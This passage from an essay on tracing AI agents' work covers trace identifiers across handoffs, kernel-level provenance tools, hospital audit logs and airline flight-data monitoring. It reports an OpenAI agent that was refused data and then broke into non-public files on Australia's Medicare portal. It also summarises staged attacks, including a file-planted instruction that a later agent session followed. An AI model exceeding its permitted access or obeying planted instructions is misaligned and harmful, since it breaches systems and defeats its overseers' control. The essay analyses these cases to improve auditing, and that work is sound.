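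Anthropic similarly concludes from its usage data that the model, the user and the product together produce the autonomy an agent shows in practice. Some of what people did may have made no difference, so a company that wants to know how a success rate will transfer needs to know more than what they did. It could withhold one kind of preparation in a random share of runs and compare the results, much as Khatri did with instruction files.

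### Recording the human part

Companies can record much of this work. A harness can record the instruction file's version on the topmost span, log each approval and interruption as an event, and link a run to earlier attempts at the same bug. Version control can show what people changed afterwards. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* combined Claude Code telemetry with GitHub data, though its aim was to study productivity. In the test repair, these records would recover the test, the new rule, the abandoned run and Wednesday's correction. They would miss the choice among four bugs and whatever the developer checked by hand before merging. Steps in another organisation, such as an outside accountant's office, would be even harder to link to the run.

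Privacy limits how far this can go. Anthropic's classifiers inferred users' occupations in about 70% of sessions from transcripts alone, and rated their expertise on a five-point scale. Anthropic used a tool designed to protect privacy and published only aggregate results. An employer could apply similar classifiers to the traces of named staff and use the ratings in decisions about pay or dismissal. Developers who suspected this would have good reason to ask their questions by phone, and the records would then lose the exchanges they were meant to capture. Star and Strauss pointed out in 1999 that making work visible can win recognition for the people who do it, but can also expose them to surveillance.

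Recording also takes effort. If the developer spent two minutes explaining each of the nine entries in the table, documenting a 48-second run would take 18 minutes. Software can collect versions, approvals and links with almost no effort, but only a person can explain why they chose a particular bug or stopped a run. A company could ask for such explanations on a small random sample of runs, including ones that went well, to judge what the automatic records miss.

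## Where the causal chain breaks at handoffs

In the test repair, one harness recorded all five tool calls, so they were easy to connect to the same run. Suppose the company now adds a handoff, in which the repair agent submits its patch to a review agent on another server. The review agent examines the patch, looks up the project's coding rules and has a third service run the billing tests. Several programs now record spans, and nothing connects those spans unless the programs pass an identifier along with the work.

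### One identifier for several services

Google (2019) explains why this needed a common standard. Developers could trace requests through their own services, but not through components they didn't control, such as load balancers and managed cloud services. Google and its partners designed a shared header, a line of text that accompanies a web request, and took it to W3C, the body that sets web standards. The example in W3C's *Trace Context* looks like this:

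`traceparent: 00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01`

The hyphens separate the version, the trace identifier, the identifier of the span that made the request, and flags that control sampling. The trace identifier stays the same at every hop, as http.dev explains, while the span identifier changes. If the repair agent's harness sends this header with the patch, the review service keeps the trace identifier, opens its own span and puts that span's identifier into the headers of the requests it sends. The spans would look like this, with each identifier shortened to its last four digits.

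| Span | Recorded by | Identifier | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair run | Repair agent's harness | 5c1e | none |
| Submit patch | Repair agent's harness | 3331 | 5c1e |
| Review patch | Review service | 90af | 3331 |
| Look up coding rules | Rules service | 7b08 | 90af |
| Run billing tests | Test service | d274 | 90af |

Tracing software can collect these rows in any order and attach each one to its parent, forming a tree that runs from the repair through the submission to the review, where it splits into two branches. The header contains only identifiers, and each service sends its spans to whatever store it uses. Assembling the tree therefore requires either collecting all the spans in one store or being able to search all the stores.

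A span can have only one parent, even when the work has several causes. If the review agent waits until evening and examines 20 patches together, choosing one submission as the parent would leave out the other 19. OpenTelemetry therefore lets a span link to other spans, including those in different traces, by storing their trace and span identifiers. The evening review would start its own trace and link to all 20 submissions. But the links are stored with the review, so the trace of a single repair still ends at the submission unless the tracing product can also find the links that point to a given span.

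### How the identifier gets lost

The chain probably breaks most often when a service doesn't pass the header on. W3C allows tracing tools either to forward the header unchanged or to add spans of their own. If the review service only forwarded the header, the review would be missing from the tree, but the billing tests would still be linked to the submission. If it dropped the header, the test service would receive a request with no identifier. Software then usually starts a new trace. Dapr's *W3C trace context overview* states that Dapr, a toolkit for connecting services, creates a new trace identifier when a request arrives without one. The company ends up with two traces, and neither looks incomplete. Some companies deliberately break the chain where requests enter their network, so that outsiders can't influence what their tracing systems record.

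A queue separates the two sides in time, so if the repair agent leaves its patch in one, the harness has to store the identifiers in the queued message, and the program that picks the message up has to read them. A scheduled job is harder to connect because the clock starts it, so no caller can send a header. A nightly job that releases all approved patches can link to the repairs only if someone stored a trace identifier with each patch.

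The causal chain breaks whenever a person carries a result from one agent run to another. If a developer pastes an agent's final message into a ticket, and a colleague starts another agent from that ticket, the second run has no technical connection to the first. A company can preserve the connection by adding a trace identifier field to its tickets, but that doesn't help when someone passes on the result in a meeting.

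Sampling and deletion can also break the chain, even when every service passes it on correctly. Suppose the company and an outside test provider each keep 1% of traces. If both follow the sampling flag in the header, they keep the same 1%. If each chooses independently, they both keep their half of the trace for only one handoff in 10,000. Even when both halves are kept, one may be deleted sooner. If the company deletes records after 90 days and the provider after 30, an investigator on day 45 will find the company's record of the submission but not the provider's record of the tests that followed.

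### Links through shared files

An agent can also influence a later run through something it writes. Suppose the repair agent saves a note that the company rounds every invoice line, and three weeks later another agent reads the note and changes the credit notes to match. The second agent's trace may include the step that read the note, but not where the note came from. AgentSight follows an agent's child processes and looks for events soon after a model's reply, so it can't link the two runs either, because the second agent is an unrelated process that runs weeks later.

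*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attaches the causal link to the file itself. Like AgentSight, it works inside the operating system's kernel. When the agent sends a new prompt, AgentLoupe assigns that exchange a numbered label, and any process the agent starts inherits it. When a labelled process writes a file, the system stores the label for that file. Another process that later opens the file receives the label, even if the first agent stopped long ago. The same happens with network connections.

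Labels that spread on contact could soon cover the whole machine, so each independent prompt starts a new label and stores only a reference to the old one. The credit-note agent would therefore have its own chain of events, with a pointer to the chain that produced the note.

Bao and colleagues tried AgentLoupe on two staged attacks. In one, an agent set up a scheduled job that did harm after the agent had exited. In the other, one session left a harmful instruction in a file, and a later session followed it. AgentLoupe connected each outcome to the model exchange that caused it. They argue from AgentSight's design that it would have missed both, but leave a direct comparison to future work. They haven't measured how often AgentLoupe draws a false link or misses a true one, so their claim of complete coverage goes beyond the evidence. AgentLoupe slowed three tasks by 4.5 to 8.0%, compared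 with 1.7 to 4.5% for AgentSight, averaged over five runs.

A label shows that a process opened a file, but not that the contents changed what it did. Since the labels exist only in one machine's kernel, they presumably don't survive when the note goes to another company by email. A shared database could also cause trouble, because a single server process reads and writes entries for every agent. If that process picks up one agent's label, it may pass the label on to all the others.

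### Messages between agents

Agents that send each other messages are easier to trace if someone instruments both ends. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* presents llmmas-otel, a tool that adds tracing to existing teams of software agents. Developers mark a few points in their code, and the tool records one span when an agent sends a message and another when the recipient receives it. Both spans include the sender, the recipient, and the message's identifier and digital fingerprint. The tool can also put the trace identifiers into the message and restore them on arrival.

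The tool can also deliberately delay, drop or shorten a handoff message. Its developers tested one-second delays on 30 programming tasks, running each task five times per condition. They used a small demonstration, in which a planning agent hands its plan to a coding agent, and ChatDev, a larger team of agents that design, write and test programs. They divided the extra running time by the length of the delay, so a value of 1 means one second of delay added one second to the total running time.

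| System | Delayed step | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Planner's model call | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| Demonstration | Message from planner to coder | 1.30 | 1.39 |
| ChatDev | First model call in planning | 48.1 | 13.9 |
| ChatDev | Message from planner to coder | 59.2 | 6.6 |

The ChatDev figures don't establish the paper's conclusion that a small delay can cascade through a team that exchanges many messages. Delaying the message was worse by the mean, but delaying the model call was worse by the median, which suggests that a few very long runs dominate the means. A pause doesn't change the text of any message. The extra 48 or 59 seconds might come from timeouts, or equally from runs in which the agents happened to talk for longer. The paper doesn't report how much running times varied without a delay, or test whether the traces connected messages correctly.

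Agents from different companies usually need a shared protocol. An MCP tool call is a message with an optional field for extra data, and OpenTelemetry's conventions recommend putting the `traceparent` value there. MCP can also connect two programs on one machine without a web request, so there is no header to use. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, gives messages and tasks their own identifiers and normally runs over web requests, which can include the W3C header. With either protocol, the receiver may ignore the trace identifier.

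Even a receiver that uses the identifier doesn't send its spans back. A company that hands a task to another firm's agent over A2A gets status updates and finished outputs, but not the remote agent's tool calls or reasoning. A2A was designed this way so that firms can cooperate without exposing how their agents work. Each firm keeps its own telemetry, so joining their traces requires an agreement between them.

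### Two halves of the Medicare record

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicines as part of an internal test. The portal offers researchers aggregate figures, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the agent chose to "scale the fence" after it was refused certain information. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records, and that the information accessed included aggregate statistics and internal file names.

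OpenAI and Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, each had their own records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* builds a timeline from the emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November. The timeline shows how long it took to bring the two sides together.

| Australian eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, 4 to 5 am | The agent breaches the portal |
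| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date |
| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails an address for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September, 2:12 pm | Agency staff find the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline |
| 16 September | Australia's signals intelligence agency asks OpenAI for more context |
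| 18 September | The agency is still checking its logs against OpenAI's account |

The breach took place on 18 June in the United States but on 19 June in eastern Australia, so someone searching for 18 June in a log kept in eastern Australian time would have missed it.

The agency used OpenAI's account as a guide to its own logs, and used the logs to test whether the account was complete. Separate records made this possible, since a single trace written by OpenAI's software could not have served as an independent check on OpenAI. But the check began only after the email arrived. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the breach "might not have been discovered" without it. A shared trace identifier would have made the two records easier to match,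 but it would not have given anyone at either organisation a reason to look. If OpenAI's test graded only the agent's final answer, the run may well have counted as a success, and OpenAI found the breach in a review that followed the attack on Hugging Face.

Kwon said that OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* also quotes an OpenAI statement that attributes the gap to "validating and investigating the facts". Yet some of those facts were in the agency's logs, which OpenAI could not read. Kwon conceded that it is better to inform people even with partial information. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* adds that OpenAI now monitors models in training in real time, and that this let it alert the state of New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours.

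Delay matters partly because logs expire. OpenAI's email came 83 days after the breach, so an organisation that deletes server logs after 60 days would have had none left to compare with OpenAI's account. The problem is likely to recur. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents with its agents, and its review reaches back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Some of those organisations may learn about events for which only OpenAI still has records.

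Much of the Medicare record isn't public. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including one to consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes, citing the Guardian, that the government released neither the review's findings nor its report. The agent's trace and the portal's server logs don't appear to be public either. Outsiders have only the two parties' word that the agent reached no patient records, although their agreement is some evidence, since they had different records and have reason to disagree.

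### Process maps across organisations

Companies that regularly work together could join their records routinely instead of waiting for an incident. Process mining offers methods for this, but *Process Mining on Distributed Data Sources* (Weisenseel, Andersen and colleagues, 2025) points out that it traditionally assumes one central event log, complete and in order. The paper describes a logistics example with no such log, in which a company flies components from New York to Amsterdam, where trucks collect them for a factory in Utrecht. A thunderstorm may divert the flight to Brussels, but neither the trucking firm nor the customer has a direct channel to the flight operator. Researchers have predicted such diversions from the aircraft's publicly broadcast positions. Outside signals like these can replace part of a partner's log, but only for events that can be observed publicly.

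The simplest way to join two companies' logs is for both to record the same case identifier. Without one, an analyst may be unable to match outcomes to the work that led to them. Suppose a company sends 100 patches to an outside reviewer, and its agent tested 60 of them after the last edit. The reviewer rejects 20. If the companies exchange only these totals, the rejected patches could all be untested or all be tested, so the rejection rate could be anywhere from 0 to 50% for untested patches and from 0 to 33% for tested ones. With a shared identifier, the analyst could match each rejection to its test record and calculate both rates.

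That identifier also lets anyone who holds both logs follow each customer's case through both companies. The companies can replace invoice numbers with fingerprints before sharing the logs, but a plain fingerprint gives little protection. A six-digit number has only a million possible values, and a computer can fingerprint them all in about a second and look for matches. The companies can prevent this by computing the fingerprints with a secret key that the analyst doesn't have. The analyst can still follow each case, though, and may recognise a customer from an unusual sequence of steps.

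The companies could also summarise their data before sharing it, for example by reporting each week's rejections for each type of bug. Weisenseel and colleagues warn that although summarising reduces the risk of exposing personal information, it may make the analysis less certain. Their research agenda lists as an open question which techniques can protect privacy without showing the analyst whole cases. For an agent's work, a reasonable compromise might be to exchange full records for a small random sample of handoffs, including successful ones, under an agreement that limits who may read them.

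### What a parent link means

A complete chain of identifiers would show which step called which. In the extended repair, the submission is the parent of the review, and the review is the parent of the billing tests. If the patch then works for a year, none of these links shows that the review contributed to that. The patch may already have been right when the repair agent submitted it, and the reviewer may have passed it unchanged.

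The Medicare case raises the same difficulty. Marles linked the intrusion to a refusal by the portal, while in the timeline from the tabled documents, the agent turned to the portal after failing to get data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Both accounts may be true. OpenAI's trace could show the order of events, but not whether either refusal led the agent to break in, because the agent might have found the weakness and used it anyway. OpenAI could investigate this by rerunning the agent from the stored input, with and without each refusal, against a copy of the portal.

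Developers can test their own handoffs in a similar way. With llmmas-otel, they could drop or shorten the planner's message in a random half of runs and compare the quality of the finished programs. The published experiments varied only the timing of messages and measured only how long the runs took, so they provide no evidence of whether the planner's message improved the programs.

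## What hospital audit logs show and distort

Services Australia used logs of who opened what to check OpenAI's account of the Medicare breach. Hospitals keep similar logs for patients' records, and for about a decade researchers have also used them to measure how clinicians spend their time. Some of these researchers had observers watch the clinicians, so there is evidence of which parts of the work the logs capture and which they miss.

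### From checking access to measuring work

An electronic health record is the software that holds a hospital's notes, test results, prescriptions and messages about its patients. Thousands of employees may be able to open the same record, so the hospital uses an audit log to check whether one of them looked up a neighbour without a medical reason. According to *Opportunities to use electronic health record audit logs to improve cancer care* (Huilgol, Adler‐Milstein and colleagues, 2022), the 2005 Security Rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, made these logs compulsory, and electronic records became common in the United States after the HITECH Act of 2009.

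Each click that displays or changes patient data adds a row to the audit log. The row records the action, the time, the patient and the user (Lou, Baratta and colleagues, 2023, *Anesthesia Clinical Workload Estimated From Electronic Health Record Documentation*). Lawyers can use these rows in malpractice cases. A log can show, for example, whether a clinician opened an important note immediately or hours after it was written (*Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia*).

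Researchers realised that audit log rows could also show when clinicians worked, on what and with whom. One study that Huilgol and colleagues describe used the logs of colorectal surgery patients to map teams, and found that each professional was connected to an average of six others per patient record. Most researchers wanted to measure how long work took, but a row records only a moment. It shows that a physician opened a blood result at 14:05:10, but not when the physician stopped reading. To get durations from an audit log, an analyst has to decide which gaps between rows count as work and which activity each gap belongs to. An agent's trace is easier to use for this because each span has a start and an end.

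### How clicks become time worked

Suppose a physician answers a patient's message and the log gains seven rows.

| Second | Action | Gap before the next action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Opens the message in the inbox | 4 s |
| 4 | Opens the latest blood results | 8 s |
| 12 | Opens an older result | 38 s |
| 50 | Opens the medication list | 2 s |
| 52 | Returns to the message | 148 s |
| 200 | Sends the reply | 3 s |
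| 203 | Closes the message | |

The usual method counts every gap up to a threshold length as work and discards longer gaps. If the analyst counts each gap as time spent on the action before it, three common thresholds give these results, in seconds.

| Longest gap that counts | Inbox | Results | Medication list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 7 | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| 45 seconds | 7 | 46 | 2 | 55 |
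| 5 minutes | 155 | 46 | 2 | 203 |

The threshold changes both the total time and what the physician seems to have spent it on. With a threshold of 45 seconds, the physician seems to have spent most of the time on results. With five minutes, it seems to have been mostly the inbox, and with five seconds, the physician seems to have read no results. Nobody can tell from the rows which is right. During the 148 seconds, the physician may have thought about the reply, phoned a pharmacist or left the room. If the physician was typing, a system that also counts keystrokes would include that time, but an audit log that records only when messages are opened and sent would not.

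The same inactivity threshold can give different totals, depending on whether the start of each long pause is counted. *Comparison of Work Patterns Between Physicians and Advanced Practice Practitioners* explains that the system from Epic, a large supplier of record systems, stops counting when it has detected no activity for five seconds. If the system keeps the first five seconds of each long pause, the total in the example is 24 seconds instead of 9.

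The analyst also has to choose whether to count time by screen or by task. The physician opened the results and the medication list only to answer the message, so all 203 seconds arguably belong to the inbox. *Exploring the Impact of In Basket Metrics*, a study of specialists at a hospital in Alberta, calls Epic's inbox time a systematic underestimate because people often have to leave the inbox to finish a task that began there.

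The threshold also matters in real data. *Characterizing electronic health record usage patterns of inpatient medicine residents* (Wang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2019) analysed 15.9 million actions by 101 physicians in training at Stanford. With a five-minute threshold, the trainees spent an average of 5.38 hours a day in the record. The researchers also tried thresholds of up to ten minutes and called the result robust, because the daily averages had a standard deviation of 28.8 minutes. That is about 9% of the average, which is tolerable for describing a working day but could hide the effect of a small improvement to the software. They didn't try thresholds shorter than five minutes, which many suppliers and researchers use.

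### What 102 studies measured and how few checked

*Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records* (Rule, Melnick and Apathy, 2022) reviews 102 studies published between July 2019 and December 2021. Forty used measures that the software vendor computed, 61 used measures that the researchers computed themselves, and one used both.

Suppliers define active time differently. Epic counts only gaps under five seconds between clicks or keystrokes. Cerner, another supplier, counts actions less than 45 seconds apart, and also any minute with more than 15 keystrokes, three mouse clicks or 1,700 pixels of mouse movement. Researchers who computed their own measures used thresholds of 30 seconds, 45 seconds, one minute, 90 seconds or five minutes. Others counted every block of one or five minutes that contained any activity. With five-minute blocks, the example above would come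 to 300 seconds, although the physician finished after 203. Of the 58 studies that reported active time in the record, only 34 explained how they defined it or cited a paper that did.

Researchers wanted to measure after-hours work because it is linked with burnout, but they disagreed about when it begins. Studies that used fixed hours defined it in seven ways, with the evening starting at 5:30, 6, 7 or 7:30 pm. A physician who answers a message at 6:30 pm is working after hours under four of the seven definitions. Other studies used the clinic's schedule, but differed over whether to allow 30 or 60 minutes around the first and last appointments.

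Only eight of the 102 studies reported validating their measures. Three compared duty hours from the logs with hours reported by physicians or tracked by GPS. Two compared the logged links between patients and clinicians with contact tracers' records or clinicians' own reports, and two compared time in the record with clinicians' estimates. One used screen recordings. None of the eight compared the logs with in-person observation. According to one of the reviewed studies, Cerner had compared its measures with direct observation of 337 clinicians but had not published the results.

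In 22 studies, the researchers listed as a limitation that clinical work also happens outside the record. In 17, they suspected that their measures undercounted time spent in the record. In six, they suspected overcounting, often because they couldn't separate work in the clinic from work at home or on the wards. These counts reflect the researchers' concerns and give little indication of how large the errors were.

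Later studies suggest that practice has changed slowly. Inactivity cutoffs still vary: *Comparison of Work Patterns* (2023) uses Epic's five seconds, *Primary Care Physician Perceptions of the Impact of CMS E/M Coding Changes* (2025) uses 60 seconds, and *Association Between Conversational Multitasking and Clinician Work Behaviors* (2025) uses five minutes. In the 60-second study, time on a note starts with the first keystroke, so reading a patient's history before typing doesn't count. *Effect of Tailored Coaching on Physicians' Electronic Health Record Proficiency*, a 2023 trial, took its objective measures from audit logs without checking their accuracy. There is also still no settled definition of the evening. *After-Hours Use of the Electronic Health Record Among Medical and Surgical Specialists* (2026) starts it at 5:30 pm on weekdays, following Epic's measure of "pajama time". These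 individual studies can't show whether validation has become more common since 2021.

### Logs beside observers

In *Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool*, Yan, Husby and colleagues (2022) studied whether a dashboard for patients with diabetes, high blood pressure or high cholesterol saved physicians time. Before relying on the audit log, they checked it event by event against the times observers recorded during 101 visits to nine primary care physicians. The table gives the average difference between the observed and logged times in minutes, with the standard deviation in brackets.

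| Event | Difference |
|---|---|
| Check-in starts | 0.6 (1.5) |
| Check-in ends | 1.0 (2.9) |
| Medical assistant logs in | 0.2 (1.7) |
| Medical assistant logs off | 0.1 (0.5) |
| Physician logs in | −0.2 (1.5) |
| Physician logs off | 0.3 (1.9) |
| Physician enters the room | No log entry |
| Physician leaves the room | No log entry |

On average, the logged times were close to the observed ones. The largest difference was for check-in, partly because the observers started timing when staff called the patient to the desk, while the log started when staff opened the check-in screen. The times matched less closely for individual visits. For the physician's login, they were at least a minute apart in at least a quarter of visits. Yan and colleagues also adjusted their method after examining the visits with large discrepancies, so it might be less accurate for visits that nobody observed.

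Yan and colleagues call the steps that leave no log entry "black holes". The most important is the time between the physician's arrival and the login, when the physician and patient are probably greeting each other and talking. They give its average length as 2.6 minutes in a table and 4.6 minutes in the text, and either is substantial in a short appointment. They filled each such gap with a random value drawn from the observed distribution, which is reasonable for averages over hundreds of visits but makes the arrival time in any one visit a guess. Differences between physicians explained 62% of the variation in this gap, so drawing values without regard to the physician would also erase the habits of those who talk first and log in later.

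The main result depends partly on these repairs. In short appointments, physicians who used the dashboard spent about two minutes less in the record, while their total time in the room hardly changed. Yan and colleagues infer that the physicians probably had more time to talk. But the log doesn't record conversation, and they acknowledge that some of the time they counted as spent in the record may have been spent on physical examination between clicks.

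Observers can measure how much of a shift happens away from the computer, which an audit log can't show. For *Quantifying and Visualizing Emergency Physician Workflow* (Henreid, Ioannides and colleagues, 2026), one observer followed 20 emergency physicians for a shift each in 2019. The typical physician spent 34.1% of the shift at the computer, 26.9% with patients, 15.9% talking with staff and 9.5% on the phone. An audit log would have had few entries for the last three activities, which took up roughly half of the shift.

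Henreid and colleagues used the log only for the hours after each shift, when no observer was present. With a one-minute threshold, the log showed a median of 1.3 more hours in the record. The study does not test whether logged and observed time agree, because the two never cover the same hours. Some of the late work may also have concerned earlier shifts.

The observer's record had gaps too. To protect patients' privacy, the observer waited outside their rooms, and the study counted all the time inside as direct care. If a physician spent five minutes in a patient's room typing an order, that would count as five minutes of direct care, while an audit log could have shown the order. Observers also need rules for overlapping activities and pauses. In *Electronic Health Record Time Allocation Among Primary Care Clinicians*, an observer who watched clinicians remotely counted any typing or clicking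 in the record as record work, even if the clinician was also talking to the patient, and used a three-second threshold for pauses.

Matching totals are weaker evidence that a log is accurate than matching events. Rotenstein and Molina (2024), in *Exploration of Electronic Health Record Patterns of Emergency Physicians*, discuss a log study of 79 emergency physicians, who spent a median of 6.82 minutes in the record per patient. An earlier study by direct observation found 6.5 minutes, which Rotenstein and Molina see as a sign that the logs are usable. But the log left out time on the trackboard, a screen that lists all current patients and their pending results, which earlier work ranked as the second largest use of the record over a shift. The totals may agree because the missing trackboard time happened to offset some other difference between the studies.

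### Missing people and misplaced credit

Even with perfect thresholds, the logs could credit work to the wrong person. When a trainee writes a note and the supervising physician only confirms it, the log correctly shows the trainee's clicks, but the supervisor's average time per patient falls. A manager comparing supervisors might then think that one with many trainees documents faster. The log would be plainly wrong if a nurse used a workstation where a colleague was still logged in, because it would name the colleague.

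All 40 studies that used only suppliers' measures also left out whole professions. They covered only physicians and "advanced practice providers", mainly nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Nurses, scribes and technicians do much of a hospital's documentation, but none of these studies reported measures for them, even though some suppliers provide such measures. Their documentation is another form of the invisible work that Star and Strauss described.

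Epic's data on nurse practitioners and physician assistants count all their time in the record, but only the visits in which they saw the patient independently. If a nurse practitioner sees ten patients alone and ten with a physician, and spends 200 minutes in the record, the real average is 10 minutes per patient, but the average calculated from the data is 20. *Comparison of Work Patterns* avoids this error by dividing time by days with appointments instead of visits.

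Staff may also change their behaviour once they know that managers read the measures. If a clinic rewarded low after-hours time, its physicians might write notes during visits, or draft them outside the record and paste them in the next morning. This is a conjecture about time measures, but clinicians do adapt to what a system records. For example, the nurses who gave medicines early signed for them at the scheduled time.

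### Why researchers still use the logs

Henreid and colleagues needed one trained observer for about 150 hours to describe 20 shifts. Using audit logs, Lou and colleagues obtained 8.3 million actions by 405 anaesthesia staff in eight hospitals without an observer, covering 31,688 operations and 39,131 hours in the electronic health record. *National Comparison of Ambulatory Physician Electronic Health Record Use Across Specialties* covers 200,081 physicians at 396 organisations, and observers could not compare specialties on that scale. Clinicians know that the log exists, but it runs every day, so a study that uses it doesn't make their day unusual, as an observer with a tablet computer might.

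The logs can also show work that an observer in the operating theatre would miss, such as preparation. In 48.9% of the operations that Lou and colleagues studied, at least one clinician had opened the patient's record 12 hours or more before the anaesthetic began. Software also adds the time stamps as the work happens, whereas physicians write their notes afterwards. This difference may help to explain why Berdahl and colleagues could confirm only about half of the examinations documented in the notes.

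Audit logs become unreliable when researchers treat clicks as the work itself. Lou and colleagues measured workload by the number of logged actions and compared it with what hospitals bill. The patient's illness added over 50% more to the click count than to the bill, while the complexity of the procedure added only about a third as much to the click count as to the bill. They suggest that, if clicks are a reasonable proxy for workload, hospitals earn too little for very sick patients with minor procedures and too much for healthy patients with major ones. But a complex operation may require hours of close watching and manual work with few clicks, in which case the log would understate the work in the procedures that seemed overpaid. The finding for sick patients is more convincing, since staff review a long history in the record itself.

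### What carries over to agents

An agent has no equivalent of reading without clicking if the harness stores the model's full input. The agent's working time is also easier to measure, since each call to the model can have its own span. No threshold is necessary unless the run includes waiting. If an agent asks for permission and a person answers 20 minutes later, the run's duration includes those 20 minutes, and an analyst has to find and subtract them to get the agent's working time.

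Audit logs and traces record access to a document, but they don't show whether it affected the decision. Engineers can test this for an agent by changing the stored input and rerunning the agent, but a hospital can't repeat a physician's decision in the same way.

Assigning actions to activities is almost the same problem in agent traces as in audit logs. A search through the billing program may be part of finding the bug or checking the fix, just as viewing a blood result may be part of handling the inbox or reviewing a chart. Assigning actions to cases is a similar problem in both. Lou and colleagues found that their logs did not reliably identify the operation, so they matched rows by patient and dropped patients who had several operations in a month. A company that matched runs to bugs by file name would face the same ambiguity whenever two bugs were in one file.

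Logs can also attribute work to the wrong party. If a coding agent works through a developer's account, version control may record the agent's changes under the developer's name, much as a shared workstation could record a nurse's actions under a colleague's.

Agent traces should be easier to validate than hospital logs, because a system-level trace or a gateway can record the same run independently, at little cost and without the privacy limits that observers face in hospitals. Developers who build dashboards from traces can also report the rules behind their totals, which the suppliers tend not to do.

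The hospital evidence applies directly to people who work with agents. Suppose a code review tool logs that the developer opened the repair agent's patch at 10:03 and merged it at 10:41, with no events in between. A method that counts gaps longer than five minutes as inactivity would give a review time of zero, although the developer read the patch and worked through an invoice by hand.

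## How airlines combine flight data with observers

Airlines record ordinary flights in two ways. Equipment on the aircraft stores measurements from every flight, and on a small sample of flights a trained observer sits behind the pilots and notes how they deal with what comes up. Airlines use both because measurements rarely show why a crew did something, and observers can't be on every flight.

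### Flight data from routine flights

Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA), also called flight-data monitoring, is the routine collection and analysis of data from an airline's own flights. It began in the early 1960s at TAP Air Portugal and what is now British Airways, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Wealth of Guidance and Experience Encourage Wider Adoption of FOQA* (2004). The Foundation, an aviation-safety non-profit, counted about 25 airlines with such programmes in 1993, and about 70 had them by September 2002. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, made flight-data analysis a standard for commercial aircraft over 27 tonnes from January 2005. In the United States the analysis was voluntary, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published guidance for airlines that wanted to do it.

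The FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004) describes how airlines collect and check flight data. Sensors feed a quick access recorder, which is easier to read out than the crash-protected recorder. Some of these units store more than 2,000 different measurements, most of them once a second. Maintenance staff typically collect the data every 3 to 20 days, though some aircraft transmit it. Software on the ground compares the data with limits the airline has set, such as a maximum descent rate of 1,000 feet per minute on approach, and marks each breach as an event. Events can have several levels of severity. A 45-degree bank might only be used to track trends, while a 60-degree bank might lead to a call to the crew.

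Analysts then remove false events. Some come from faulty sensors or outdated software. Others are accurate measurements of normal flights. For example, an aircraft may follow the radio beam for one runway and then sidestep to land on the parallel one, which looks in the data like a large deviation from course.

The valid events go into a database, where analysts group them by airport, aircraft type or phase of flight. The FAA considers these aggregates more useful than detailed data from a single flight for finding the causes of systemic problems. If all types of aircraft descend too fast at one airport, the airport is probably the cause, but if only one type does, the cause may be that type or its procedures.

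The software hides anything that could identify the crew. Only a gatekeeper, typically a captain chosen by the pilots' association, can link an event to a crew, and only for a limited time. Nobody may follow up with a pilot unless the gatekeeper agrees, and the gatekeeper is normally the one who contacts the pilot.

### One fast approach

In an invented example, an airline wants its aircraft to be no more than 15 knots above their target speed once they are below 1,000 feet. An aircraft with a target of 140 knots is still flying at 158 knots at 900 feet. It slows to 143 knots by 500 feet and lands normally. Ten days later, the airline collects the data and software flags the approach.

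An analyst confirms that the event is valid by checking the speed sensor and the landing weight the software used to calculate the target speed, since a heavier aircraft has to land faster. The analyst then finds that crews were too fast on 6% of evening landings on this runway, compared with 1% elsewhere. This suggests a cause outside the cockpit, but the data doesn't identify it, so the gatekeeper phones several of the crews. The captain explains that the controller had asked for 170 knots until four miles from the runway, to keep the aircraft clear of the traffic behind it, and other crews report the same request. The airline raises the issue with air traffic control and advises pilots to refuse such requests if they can't slow down in time.

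Without the calls, the airline might have sent all these crews for training in speed control. The captain's explanation might have sounded like an excuse if the airline hadn't also compared runways. The calls rely on memory, though, and a captain may recall little about a routine landing ten days earlier.

Flags alone would misrepresent normal flying, much as an archive of failed runs would misrepresent an agent's usual work. Critics of FOQA make this point, and the FAA wrote in 2006 that FOQA relies on breached limits to generate data. But the FAA's 2004 guidance also describes routine operational measurements, which the software takes at fixed points on every flight, and recommends studying their whole distribution. These measurements can reveal a drift earlier than flags do. Suppose speeds at 1,000 feet follow a bell curve with an average of 5 knots above target and a standard deviation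 of 5 knots. About 2.3% of landings exceed the limit of 15 knots above target. If the average rises to 7 knots, 5.5% do. Over 100 landings, the number of flags would rise from about two to five or six, which could be chance. The average of 100 landings is accurate to about one knot, so a rise of two knots would be noticeable.

### Observers in the cockpit

Observers can hear the crew's conversation, which quick access recorders don't capture. In 1994 Delta Air Lines wanted to know whether its pilots used their teamwork training on ordinary flights. Observers from the airline and the University of Texas watched more than 450 flights within three months (Klinect, Murray and colleagues, *Line Operation Safety Audits (LOSA)*, 2003). The Texas researchers later broadened the method to cover how crews deal with problems and mistakes, and called it the Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA). Continental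 Airlines ran the first LOSA in 1996.

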